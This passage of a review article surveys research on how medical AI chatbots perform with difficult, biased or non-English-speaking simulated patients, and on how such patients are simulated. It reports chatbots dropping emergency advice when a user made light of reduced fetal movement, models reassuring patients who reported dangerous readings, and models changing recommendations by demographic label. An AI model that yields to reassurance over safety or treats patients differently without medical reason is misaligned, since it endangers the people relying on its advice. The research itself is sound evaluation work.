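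The 0.3% failure rate in CPB-Bench and the 20-point accuracy drop in MedDialBench measure different things. CPB-Bench scores a single reply, so a model can pass by asking a sensible question even if it would later reach the wrong diagnosis. A human doctor, or someone playing one, has also conducted the conversation up to that point and has often already collected the important facts. In MedDialBench, the doctor model has to do all the questioning itself, and the patient stays difficult until the end.

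CPB-Bench also leaves out much of what *MedDialBench* found most harmful, because it comes from transcripts, which don't reveal omissions or plausible lies. Natural mistakes vary in severity, and many are easy to handle. In one dialogue, a parent refuses vaccines for fear of autism, a myth that any recent model should recognise. The *MedDialBench* scripts, by contrast, could include the most misleading symptoms for each case.

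Li and colleagues' stress test shows how much severity matters. They edited real dialogues so that the patient reported one of 50 risky, life-threatening or impossible measurements while insisting that everything was under control. GPT-4 failed on 31 of these 50 dialogues, compared with 4 of the 65 natural dialogues with false claims. GPT-4o-mini failed on 30 of the 50 and none of the 65. Two newer models, both from 2025, did better on the edited dialogues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2. The most common failures were reassuring the patient and ignoring the measurement.

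*MedDialBench* also found that milder behaviours lowered accuracy less. Accuracy fell by 3 points when patients were merely reluctant and by 10 when they withheld information. It fell by 3 points when they occasionally contradicted themselves and by 22 when they fabricated information. If most real patients resemble the milder versions, the typical loss of accuracy will be closer to 3 points than to 20. Neither test measures how common each behaviour is, so neither can show whether they do.

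### Whether prompts or training can reduce the damage

The simplest remedy is to add a warning to the doctor model's prompt. Li and colleagues tried four prompts, and the one that explained how to handle each of the four behaviours worked best. It cut GPT-4's failures from 30 to 1, as counted by GPT-4o without human review. But it also raised the number of times GPT-4 corrected patients who had said nothing wrong, from 3 to 45 across 352 ordinary dialogues.

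For DeepSeek's standard chat model, the same prompt prevented 8 failures in 692 difficult dialogues and added 58 needless corrections in 352 ordinary ones. Ordinary messages probably outnumber difficult ones, so a clinic that used this prompt could wrongly challenge many patients for each failure it prevented. That might still be worthwhile if the failures were dangerous and the corrections only annoying, but the counts don't separate serious errors from trivial ones. GPT-5 failed only 3 times without the prompt and once with it, while its needless corrections rose from 1 to 6.

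Other prompts helped less. In Zuo and colleagues' tests with biased patients, telling the model to consider all relevant medical aspects recovered 2.5 to 5.5 points, while a warning about patient bias made two of the six models worse. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 48.6% when Gong and colleagues gave it a checklist of topics to cover, and to 48.0% when they asked it to reason step by step before each question.

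Training on difficult patients looks more promising. Liévin and colleagues at Google trained Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how its behaviour is scored. The model practised on simulated consultations, some with patients who concealed information or tried to manipulate it. On new cases with such patients, its diagnostic accuracy rose from 81.0% to 88.0%, cutting errors by more than a third, and it missed 31% fewer warning signs of serious illness.

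Both figures come from the same kind of difficult patient, so they measure how much training helped, not how much the difficult behaviour had reduced accuracy. The patients in training and testing were also language models. A doctor model could learn how simulated patients typically hide facts, which may differ from how people do it. The trained model also improved on AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD, two tests it had not trained on, so it has probably learned more than the patterns of one simulator, but those tests also use simulated patients.

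## Differences between language, literacy and demographic groups

Any patient might withhold a fact or press for a diagnosis. But if a doctor model does worse with everyone who speaks Zulu, or everyone who left school early, the same people bear its errors each time they use it. The same illness can lead to different advice for different groups by three routes:

- Wording: the group describes the same symptoms differently, and the model understands one description better than another.
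- Labels: the model is told or guesses who the patient is, and changes its advice for no medical reason.
- Presentation: the illness itself looks different. Pneumonia in a very old person may cause confusion and little fever, for example, so even a perfect account of it is harder to recognise.

Wording and label effects are faults in how the model handles a conversation. When a model misses a diagnosis because the disease presents differently in one group, the conversation isn't the problem. The model may lack medical knowledge, or the case may be hard for any doctor. Most experiments change only the wording or the label and keep the medical facts fixed, so they rule out differences in presentation as an explanation but can't measure their effect. Measuring it would require real cases from each group and doctors' accuracy on the same cases.

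### When the words change and the facts stay the same

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a language model retell 1,000 MedQA questions in a clinical voice, a financial-strain voice that focused on money and work, and a cultural voice that used family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Three physicians reviewed 300 of the retellings and found no fact missing or altered. Twelve open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 then answered the retold questions. Their average accuracy was 63.5% with the clinical voice, 54.6% with the financial-strain voice and 53.1% with the cultural voice.

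In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia had no hallucinations. Eight of 11 models diagnosed the patient correctly when the case was written in the clinical voice. In the cultural voice, the patient said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and eight of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for visual hallucinations.

The two non-clinical retellings were also more than twice as long, and most added a detail such as a home remedy. But the accuracy gap was about the same for shorter and longer retellings. In 84 cases, the retelling happened to end with the original vignette, word for word, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical voice. Missing facts can't explain that, so the added story must have lowered accuracy through its style or its extra content. Singh and colleagues treat the voices as templates, not as descriptions of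 real communities.

Telling the models to ignore how the patient talks removed only 14% of the gap. Having each model first rewrite the patient's story as a clinical vignette and then answer from the rewrite cut the gap by about half, from 9.8 to 4.7 points. However, the models sometimes invented details in the rewrites.

Typing habits can change the advice AI models give. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered each of 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit in nine ways. Some changes represented particular groups, such as hesitant language for people with health anxiety, or typos and extra spaces for people with limited English. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all now old, then advised whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or have a test or other resource.

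A model's advice can change between runs even when the text is identical, so Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the rate of such changes. The table shows the remainder, in percentage points, for advice about managing at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
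| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Overall accuracy on these written cases did not change, so some of the altered answers must have been corrections, which hid the new errors in the average.

The same team also altered 1,333 exam and dermatology cases and ran them through CRAFT-MD's simulated conversations. Diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7% whether they swapped the patient's gender, added exclamation marks or put everything in capitals. Similar drops from such different changes suggest that the models were fragile in general, rather than reacting to any one group.

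### How health literacy affects a decision aid

Patients with limited health literacy may not know the medical terms that a system relies on. *Advancing AI Trustworthiness Through Patient Simulation* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an AI decision aid for choosing antidepressants. The aid interviews the patient, matches each item of medical history to a standard term, and predicts which drugs are likely to work. If a patient who takes fluoxetine calls it a morning pill "for my nerves", the aid has to identify the drug from that description.

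The researchers built 60 medical histories from American health records. They combined these with five ways of speaking and three kinds of behaviour (cooperative, distracted and combative) to produce 500 conversations. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, simulated the patient and ran the aid.

| Way of speaking | Correct term ranked first | Correct term in top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited health literacy | 47.6% | 71.5% |
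| Functional health literacy | 69.6% | 83.1% |
| Proficient health literacy | 81.9% | 85.2% |
| Depressed | 62.0% | 79.5% |
| Anxious about illness | 63.7% | 77.9% |

The aid failed to retrieve 12.0% of items at all for patients with limited literacy, only slightly more than the 10.2% for proficient speakers. It seems to have received most of the history from both groups but matched the plainer words of patients with limited literacy to the wrong terms. These errors also affected the drug recommendations. With cooperative patients, the recommendations had an F1 score of 0.73 for proficient speakers and 0.48 for those with limited literacy. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missed recommendations.

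Some of this loss may be unavoidable without a follow-up question. In an example from the simulator's instructions, "individual psychotherapy" becomes "talked to someone", which could equally mean a friend. The gap is much larger than the 7 to 8 points that Mohamed and colleagues found between their least and most educated patients, perhaps because this aid depends heavily on matching terms. Shawon and colleagues had not yet compared their simulated patients with real ones.

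The results for behaviour are harder to interpret. Distracted and combative patients also changed the recommendations, but the effect depended on how they spoke. In addition, 10.0% of the medical items that distracted patients mentioned had no basis in their case files, compared with 0.4% for cooperative patients, so false information may explain some of the apparent effect of distraction.

### The same symptoms in another language

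A model may infer where a patient lives from the patient's language. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same 38-year-old patient to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) in six languages. The patient had had a headache for two weeks, with blurred vision and morning nausea, which could come from a tension headache or from dangerous pressure inside the skull. Wong ran each version 30 times, then repeated the test with a sentence placing the patient in the United States.

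| Language | Sent to emergency room, no location given | Sent to emergency room, patient in the US |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model is unlikely to have given different advice across languages because it misunderstood the symptoms. It rated them almost equally severe in every language, at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10, and when it translated the Japanese message into English before assessing it, the emergency rate rose from 0% to 37%. Placing the English speaker in Tokyo lowered the rate from 30% to 7%. Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and follows that country's medical customs. If so, a Hindi speaker in San Francisco would get advice meant for someone in India.

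That explanation doesn't fit the last column very well. If only location mattered, everyone in the United States should get about the same advice, yet the model recommended the emergency room to Chinese and Arabic speakers more than twice as often as to English speakers. Perhaps its advice reflects an assumption that they have no regular doctor there, but the experiment doesn't test this. The experiment also covers only one set of symptoms, and without doctors' answers for comparison it can't show which rate is right. A chatbot could at least ask where the user is, as Wong suggests.

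Models may also have less medical knowledge in some languages. *HealMed* (2026) compared scores on medical questions in nine languages. The five proprietary models scored 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with more training text, such as English and Spanish. The gap was 21.7 points for Qwen3-32B, the best of the other models. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) covered 20 languages and also found the largest problems in those with little training text. It improved scores considerably by training models on multilingual medical data. Both studies used benchmark questions, not consultations.

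Translating the conversation is an alternative, but it can introduce errors. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professional translators on hospital discharge instructions in Spanish and Portuguese. In Haitian Creole, they made significantly more errors that could affect care.

### Mixed languages in working chatbots

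People often mix languages and scripts when they type. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp chatbots with simulated users over more than 5,000 conversation turns. One chatbot supports people with questions about hearing in South Africa, one coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, and one decides who can join a breathing-rehabilitation programme in India. Local staff checked the simulated users against real conversations. Some users misspelled a local brand name for paracetamol. Others used a Hindi expression that literally means nausea but often just means feeling unwell.

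Mittal and colleagues ran each chatbot on MedGemma, Google's open medical model, and on either ChatGPT or Claude. In India, MedGemma handled every English conversation correctly, but in Hindi and mixed Hindi and English it repeatedly missed short qualifying phrases, such as the words for "only for a week", that determined whether the person could safely join the programme. The team reported no scores by language, so the size of the gap is unknown.

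The most dangerous failure, which occurred with all the underlying models, was that the chatbots recognised an emergency but backed down when the user made light of it. One simulated user in Kenya was 32 weeks pregnant and had noticed her baby moving less. When she suggested that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot agreed that this could be normal. At first, the Kenyan chatbot maintained its emergency advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After the team changed the chatbot's instructions and the software around the model, it did so in all nine.

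That improvement is encouraging, but the team tested its fixes on problems it already knew about, and the lead researchers work for the company that makes the simulator. Mittal and colleagues also made no matched comparison between languages, so they can't show whether Swahili or Zulu speakers were more likely than English speakers to get the false reassurance.

*Script Gap* (2025) compared triage of real Indian-language messages written in their native scripts and in Latin letters. It estimated that the difference could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at one maternal health organisation.

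### When a simulator caricatures a dialect

When researchers test a dialect, they often have a language model write it. Lee, Chang and Yang (2025), in *Enhancing Patient-Physician Communication*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 to play patients who speak African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar. Each model answered six routine questions about each of six cases. One prompt told the model to talk as many African Americans do. Another listed 37 features of the dialect without mentioning race, and a third did both.

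The models dropped more sounds, as in "feelin'", when the prompt mentioned race than when it listed the dialect's features. GPT-4 did so 68 times with the first prompt and 32 times with the second, and Llama 3.3 did so 245 and 200 times. The models also added casual speech that isn't particular to the dialect. Llama 3.3, for example, used "doc" for "doctor" 112 times across all the prompts. Yet the models used hardly any of the distinctive words on the list, such as "finna" for something about to happen. Lee and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to stereotypes in the training data.

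A caricature of how patients speak could bias a test in either direction. Exaggerated speech might cause the doctor model to make more mistakes than real patients' speech would. A simulator that changes only the grammar might cause fewer, because it keeps the clinical vocabulary. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) had a model translate health questions literally, which produced "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". Few patients, in any dialect, are likely to call their own weight loss unexplained. As the title indicates, researchers' conclusions about bias can depend on how they signal the patient's group.

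Lee and colleagues studied only how the patient talks and did not test diagnosis. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) is closer to patient care because it includes naturally written health questions as well as synthetic ones. But its task is to find a doctor's existing answer to each question. This is easier to score than a consultation and involves no follow-up questions.

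### Whether the model reacts to who the patient is

To isolate a label effect, researchers add a description of the patient to an otherwise identical case. Omar, Soffer and colleagues did this in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. In the version that *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models, which included GPT-4o from 2024, are all now well out of date.

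The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. A later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, reports that LGBTQIA+ subgroups received recommendations for mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as other groups. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, reports that the models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

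Mount Sinai describes the altered decisions as occasional, which is consistent with a sixfold difference if the recommendation is rare. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, an added prompt reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

Adjusting advice to a patient's demographic label is sometimes medically justified, because age and sex change the odds of many diseases, and a person who sleeps on the street can't easily rest at home. But the review found no support in clinical reasoning or guidelines for the differences that Omar and colleagues measured. Many of those differences were towards more care, which carries different risks from under-triage, but an unnecessary invasive procedure can also do serious harm.

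Other studies found patterns that vary by model and task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found frequent bias by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, but less by education. One of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication. *Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) found that models gave Indigenous and intersex patients advice that was harder to read. Even if such advice is accurate, it could widen the gap that the Oxford trial found between what a chatbot mentions and what its user concludes.

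Removing a patient's gender from the text doesn't necessarily prevent differences in advice, because a model can infer it. Gourabathina and colleagues removed all mention of gender, asked each model to infer it, and still found differences in advice between patients inferred to be women and those inferred to be men. When gender was stated, models wrongly told women not to see a clinician more often than they did men after most of the wording changes. Adding extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men.

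A 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, however, found no significant effect of race or gender. A test with few cases in each group can easily miss a small difference, but newer models may also be less affected by demographic labels. These labels may matter less in chatbot use anyway, because few people asking about chest pain begin by stating their race or income, while all of them have to describe the pain.

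### Children, people with dementia and speakers of smaller languages

None of these experiments measures how accuracy changes when the patient is a child or has dementia. Parents spoke for their children in some of the South African simulations, but Mittal and colleagues did not compare these cases with those of adults who described their own symptoms. *Same child, different risk* concerns children, but it examines demographic bias in how models explain obesity.

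Shawon and colleagues drew their patients' ages from a research database in which 0.14% of the relevant people were aged 13 to 19 and about 5% were 80 to 89. Sixty patients drawn this way would include about three people in their eighties and probably no teenagers. The simulated patient closest to one with dementia may be the highly confused persona in Kyung and colleagues' simulator, but that persona has a good memory. A realistic test would probably also need to simulate a relative, who often does much of the talking.

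Most of the evidence for speakers of less-resourced languages comes from benchmark questions and translation tests. The South African chatbot has users who write in Zulu, but its published scores combine all its languages. A clinic in Durban could look up how well a model answers medical questions in Zulu, but it would struggle to find how often the model reaches the right diagnosis when a Zulu speaker describes the symptoms.

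## How a difficult patient is simulated

If no results exist for a group, such as people with dementia, a tester can try to simulate such patients. Writing "you forget things" into a prompt is easy, but getting a language model to forget some things without changing anything else is much harder. The model may ignore the instruction, invent symptoms or reveal the whole case in its first reply, and each of these mistakes changes the doctor model's score.

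### Getting the model to misbehave

Companies train language models to be helpful, and the models tend to stay helpful even when they play an unhelpful patient. *MedDialBench* tested four leading models in the patient role before its main experiment. Each model played two patients, one with lymphoma and one with haemorrhoids, with every difficult trait at its extreme level. The test checked for nine scripted behaviours, such as hiding night sweats at first, admitting to a neck lump when questioned, and contradicting the timeline.

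Claude Opus 4.5 carried out all nine behaviours, Qwen3-Max six, Gemini 3 Pro five and GPT-5.1 two. GPT-5.1 withheld some facts but otherwise played a cooperative, mildly reserved patient. No content filter stopped any of the four models, so a tester who looked only for refusals would have missed these failures. The failure was easier to see in AgentClinic, where GPT-4 openly refused to play biased patients.

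The pilot covered only two cases, so the exact scores mean little, but smaller, cheaper models had similar trouble. The best of the four tested managed five of the nine behaviours. When playing only one difficult trait at a time, the two best small models scored 0.56 to 0.59 out of 1 for following the script, compared with 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.5. They were especially poor at speaking incoherently and at fabricating, where scores fell as low as 0.15. Fabrication caused the largest loss of accuracy in the main experiment, which could have missed this most important result if a cheaper model had played the patient.

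A patient model that doesn't always follow its instructions to be difficult makes the doctor model look better than it is. For example, if a behaviour lowers accuracy by 20 points whenever the patient shows it, but the patient model shows it in only half the dialogues, the tester will measure a loss of 10 points.

Safety training may be part of the cause. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that it weakens models' portrayals of villains and morally ambiguous characters. It may also weaken their portrayal of a frightened patient who lies about drinking, since that role also calls for deception. Long conversations may add to the problem. *An Agentic AI Framework for Training General Practitioner Student Skills* (2025) warns that without careful control, a role-playing model slips back into the tone of an agreeable assistant after four to six turns. The consultations in *MedDialBench* averaged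 9 to 18 turns with cooperative patients, long enough for this to happen.

Testers can check whether a simulated patient stays in character. In *MedDialBench*, a judge model read 100 dialogues, 70 of them with difficult patients. It found every assigned behaviour in 94.3% of those 70, and no unassigned difficult behaviour. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians read 32 simulated dialogues and judged that the patients kept to their challenging personas. Liévin and colleagues' simulator checks each draft reply for eleven faults before sending it, including being too cooperative and knowing more than a patient could.

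### Keeping the facts true while the speech gets worse

A model that does follow instructions can follow them too freely. Told to be confused, it may complain of a sore leg that isn't in the case file, and the answer key may then no longer fit the patient. VeriSim, the simulator that Mansouri and colleagues built, deals with this by checking every reply before the doctor model receives it:

1. Generate. A language model receives the patient's record without the diagnosis, the conversation so far, and two communication barriers, such as poor memory and limited health literacy, each with a severity level. It writes a reply of under 50 words.
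2. Split. A second call to the same model breaks the reply into single medical claims and discards fear, hesitation and small talk.
3. Look up. For each claim, the software finds the five closest entries in an index of medical terms. The index draws on the Unified Medical Language System, a US government database that links the many names for the same condition or drug. It also marks which entries belong to this patient's record.
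4. Judge. The model compares each claim with the record and the five entries. A claim passes if the record supports it, or if it is too vague to check, such as "I feel weird".
5. Regenerate. If a claim fails, the patient model tries again with a note explaining the mistake. After two failed attempts, the software sends a stock reply that contains no medical information.

The index lets the check accept a "blood pressure pill" but reject an invented diabetes pill. For a patient who takes metoprolol, the closest entry to "blood pressure pill" is "antihypertensive therapy". That term does not appear in the record, so a program that only matched words would reject the claim. But the search also finds metoprolol, with a note that it treats high blood pressure, so the claim passes. For the diabetes pill, the search finds metformin and other diabetes drugs. None of them fits the record, so the patient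 model has to rewrite its reply, with a reminder of which drugs the patient takes.

Mansouri and colleagues compared the full loop with two simpler versions.

| Check on the patient's replies | Invented symptoms | Realism (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 4.18 |
| A language model without the index | 17.8% | 4.11 |
| Full loop | 6.7% | 4.05 |

The loop removed almost three quarters of the inventions and barely affected realism. A judge model measured the invention rates, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of a physician and a nurse on 300 conversations. The remaining 6.7% are probably inventions that the check fails to recognise. On 200 claims labelled by the physician and nurse, the check caught 71 of 79 inventions and wrongly rejected 5 of 121 true statements. The inventions it missed resembled something in the record, such as a drug of the same class as one the patient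 takes.

A simulated patient's facts stay true only in a limited sense. When VeriSim's forgetful patient changes "three days ago" to "maybe last week?", the reply still counts as true because the chest pain is real, even though a wrong date could change the diagnosis.

VeriSim's check also rejects any reply that contradicts an earlier one, which is a strange rule for a simulator of difficult patients. If the model applies this rule strictly, a patient who is ashamed of drinking can't admit to it after first denying it. *MedDialBench* avoids this problem by writing contradictions and false statements into each patient's script. It is therefore better for studying false information, while VeriSim is better for simulating patients who are vague or leave things out.

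### Deciding what the patient reveals and when

A simulated patient can also spoil a test by revealing true information too early. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) calls unprompted oversharing a documented problem with simulated patients. If the patient recites the whole case file when the doctor model asks what is wrong, the test no longer measures how well the model asks questions. Mentioning the result of a scan that hasn't happened yet is even worse.

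Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, set out strict rules for this. They turned 4,041 real visits to an emergency department into simulated triage interviews and divided each record into three parts:

- Facts the clinician has from the start, such as age, sex, first vital signs and earlier diagnoses.
- Facts the patient can report in conversation, such as the main complaint, how bad the pain is and which medicines they take at home.
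- Facts that neither side receives, such as later measurements, drugs given in the department, the final diagnosis and the urgency level that staff recorded.

The patient model never receives the final diagnosis, so it can't reveal it. A checking model then links each fact in the conversation to an entry in the record and to the turn in which it first appeared. In one example, the patient reports nausea and abdominal discomfort in the first turn and rates the pain at 6 out of 10 in the second. High blood pressure and diabetes come up in the third turn, and three medicines in the fourth.

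If the doctor model underestimates the urgency, a tester can use this log to check whether the model never received the decisive fact or received it and didn't use it. The final answer alone doesn't show which happened.

Zhu, Shi and Zhou had eleven models interview the same simulated patients. Every model had obtained about 19% of the facts the patient could report after two rounds of questions and answers, and about 53% after six. The models differed only later, once they had run out of obvious questions, and by the tenth round their totals ranged from 58% to 68%. Claude Fable 5 obtained 63.9%, less than the far smaller MedGemma 1.5 at 67.7%. Yet Claude Fable 5 was the best of the eleven at judging urgency from a finished conversation, so a model that interprets answers well doesn't necessarily ask the best questions.

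The personas in this test change how the patients talk but never which facts they have, so the patients are not difficult in the sense of hiding or distorting anything. A tester could use the same kind of log with a patient who withholds information, to confirm that the patient held back the intended facts and to see which question led the patient to reveal them.

Real patients also raise subjects that nobody asked about. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated patient an ordered agenda of questions, disclosures and corrections, each with a condition for when to bring it up. Some agendas come from real online consultations in China. In one of these, a patient who had undergone surgery for kidney cancer asked whether it was risky to postpone a scan, then worried about radiation when the doctor suggested more frequent scans. The simulated patients introduce at most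 one new topic per turn and keep a question open until they get a proper answer. If the record doesn't cover something, they usually say they don't know. This is more realistic than the rule in Liao and colleagues' simulator, which has the patient say no.

According to three judge models, 97.9% to 99.5% of the checkable replies agreed with the record, and patients completed 98.3% to 99.3% of their agenda items. Scores from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had also played the patients, were the highest, but the other two judges' scores were close. The completion rate is high partly because the simulated patients are designed to bring up all their remaining items towards the end, whether or not the right moment has come, while a real person may leave without mentioning their main worry.

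### Behaviours that overlap or never change

Changing one behaviour in a simulated patient often changes another, even when each has its own setting. For example, a patient who dominates the conversation leaves the doctor less room for questions and therefore reveals less. *MedDialBench* acknowledges this overlap and tries to limit it by letting one setting control how much the patient reveals per turn, while the others control only how the patient says it. This is meant to stop an incoherent patient from revealing the whole history in one long, rambling reply. It worked only partly, since the incoherent patients still revealed slightly more than the cooperative ones. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), a simulator of mental health interviews, also treats the length of a reply and the depth of disclosure as separate variables.

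Mansouri and colleagues tested the effect of combining barriers, using Qwen-2.5-72B as the doctor model. It scored 84.5% with cooperative patients, 9.7 points lower with one barrier, 15.3 lower with two and 18.0 lower with three. Realism fell from 4.18 with one barrier to 3.71 with three, because short replies that expressed several barriers at once sounded unnatural.

If two barriers acted independently, accuracy would be about 66.2% (74.8 × 74.8 ÷ 84.5), using a rough version of the ratio in *MedDialBench*. Actual accuracy was 69.2%, giving a ratio of actual to expected accuracy of about 1.05, so the barriers did not make each other worse. This fits the *MedDialBench* finding that only fabrication made combinations worse than expected, since VeriSim blocks most invented symptoms.

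Most simulators also keep the patient's behaviour fixed throughout the conversation. *MedDialBench* does this deliberately, so that every doctor model faces the same patient. A script can still include a condition, such as revealing a fact only after reassurance, but the patient doesn't become more open in general. Real patients often open up as they come to trust the doctor. Mansouri and colleagues list varying the severity of the behaviour with rapport as future work.

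Simulators for psychiatry have gone further, probably because trust matters so much there. In *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026), the patient can reveal each hidden fact only after a specific condition is met and trust reaches a minimum level. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate, stays the same when they are neutral and falls when they are dismissive. The model that writes the patient's replies isn't given a hidden fact until the patient can reveal it, so it can't disclose the fact early.

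*PatientAct* (2026) simulates therapy clients with seven levels of trust, which come from a study of 212 real counselling sessions. A client may become visibly uncomfortable if the therapist raises a sensitive topic too soon. *MEDPI* (Fajardo V., Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) does something similar in general medicine. After every message from the doctor model, another language model updates the patient's scores for 27 emotions, which influence what the patient remembers and says.

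Patients who react to the doctor's manner are more lifelike, but they make doctor models harder to compare. A polite model may obtain more facts than a blunt one and so score higher. Earning trust is a real clinical skill, so the score should reflect it, but the tester then needs a log of disclosed facts to separate the effect of manners from that of reasoning. A language model also determines how the patient feels about the doctor's behaviour. If it overrates stock phrases of sympathy, doctor models that use them will do better with simulated patients than with real ones.

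### Why two tests give different answers about unclear speech

For their main experiment, Mansouri and colleagues ran 300 cases with each of seven open-weight doctor models from 2023 and 2024. Some cases came from a synthetic dataset and others from real emergency department records. They tested each model on a cooperative version of every patient and on a version with two barriers, which ranged from mild to severe.

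| Doctor model | Cooperative patient | Patient with two barriers | Points lost | Increase in conversation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 15.3 | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 | 35.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.2% | 63.1% | 16.1 | 36.0% |
| Meditron-70B | 78.4% | 62.8% | 15.6 | 35.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | 64.2% | 41.8% | 22.4 | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 21.6 | 48.8% |
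| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 24.5 | 55.1% |

The three small models lost about 23 points on average and the four large ones about 16. Extra training on medical text made little difference. BioMistral-7B, a medical version of Mistral-7B, lost only about two points less than the original.

Some of the errors behind these numbers are debatable. In one printed conversation, a 54-year-old woman with chest pain, a racing heart and tingling insisted that she was having a heart attack. The doctor model ordered heart tests and mentioned that anxiety could also explain the symptoms. The test counted this as wrong because the correct diagnosis was a panic attack, but many physicians would presumably have ordered the same tests. In a clearer failure, a 21-year-old man with HIV was too embarrassed to mention his genital sores, and the doctor model suggested infectious mononucleosis, or glandular fever.

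What VeriSim counts as "noise" largely explains why losses of 15 to 25 points seem to conflict with *MedDialBench*, where vague and incoherent speech did no measurable harm. The table lists the instructions for level 3, the most severe in the main experiment.

| VeriSim barrier | What the patient does at level 3 | Main effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Mixes up events or merges separate episodes | Missing or false information |
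| Health literacy | Uses very basic words and points vaguely at the body | Unclear expression |
| Emotional state | Amplifies every symptom and expects the worst | False information |
| Communication style | Keeps changing the subject | Unclear expression |
| Social and cultural factors | Shares little and at first denies stigmatised behaviour | Missing or false information |
| Cognitive processing | Insists on a self-diagnosis and dismisses other evidence | Pressure on the conclusion |

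Of the six barriers, only health literacy and communication style mainly affect how the patient speaks. Just one of the 15 possible pairs combines those two, so nearly all the difficult patients also hid something, distorted something or argued for a diagnosis. Mansouri and colleagues attribute the losses to a mixture of ambiguous language, withheld information and irrelevant additions.

Unclear speech probably caused some of the failures, however. Of the failures analysed, 38.2% involved everyday terms, such as "sugar problems" for diabetes, that the doctor model never clarified. Another 43.6% involved rambling or emotional answers that misled the doctor model. For example, a patient with pneumonia who talks about a family trip may lead it to suspect an infection caught while travelling.

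Such speech may have been more harmful in VeriSim because its patients must reply in fewer than 50 words. They also don't volunteer symptoms, so a digression replaces useful information. Gong and colleagues' patients were also limited, to three facts per reply, whereas the incoherent patients in *MedDialBench* could ramble at length.

VeriSim's doctor models are also much weaker than GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the others in *MedDialBench*. A stronger model is more likely to know what a patient means by "sugar", or to ask. VeriSim's small models had larger losses than its bigger ones, which is consistent with this, although none of its seven models is close to the current state of the art.

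A tester could separate these explanations by running newer doctor models with only VeriSim's health literacy and communication style barriers, with and without the 50-word limit. The 15-point loss "under noise" depends heavily on counting hidden symptoms and exaggeration as noise. A clinic can't use that figure to estimate accuracy with its own patients, because it averages over a mixture of barriers the researchers chose and doesn't describe any one kind of patient.

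## Whether simulated patients represent real ones

Mansouri and colleagues' simulated patients scored well for realism, but the ratings describe individual conversations. Whether a simulator represents real patients depends on three separate standards:

- Realism: a single conversation looks like one with a real patient.
- Variety: a large set of conversations varies as much as real ones do, and in the same ways.
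- Prediction: a doctor model's results with simulated patients predict its results with people.

A simulator can be realistic but have no variety. It might always play the same typical patient, who is mildly worried whatever her illness, describes her main symptom in two plain sentences, and forgets to mention one of her tablets until the doctor asks. Plenty of real patients are like this, so a physician who reads one transcript has no reason to doubt it. A physician who reads fifty will notice that only the disease changes. Such a simulator would probably also be poor at predicting how a doctor model performs with real patients, because a model that does well with this patient could still fail with someone who denies taking any tablets.

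Even a varied set of simulated patients may not predict how well a doctor model performs with real ones. The simulated patients could match real ones in mood, memory and talkativeness but differ in some unmeasured way that affects the doctor model. Conversely, a simulator that produces stilted dialogue might still correctly rank ten doctor models by how well they perform with real patients.

### Conversations that people mistake for real ones

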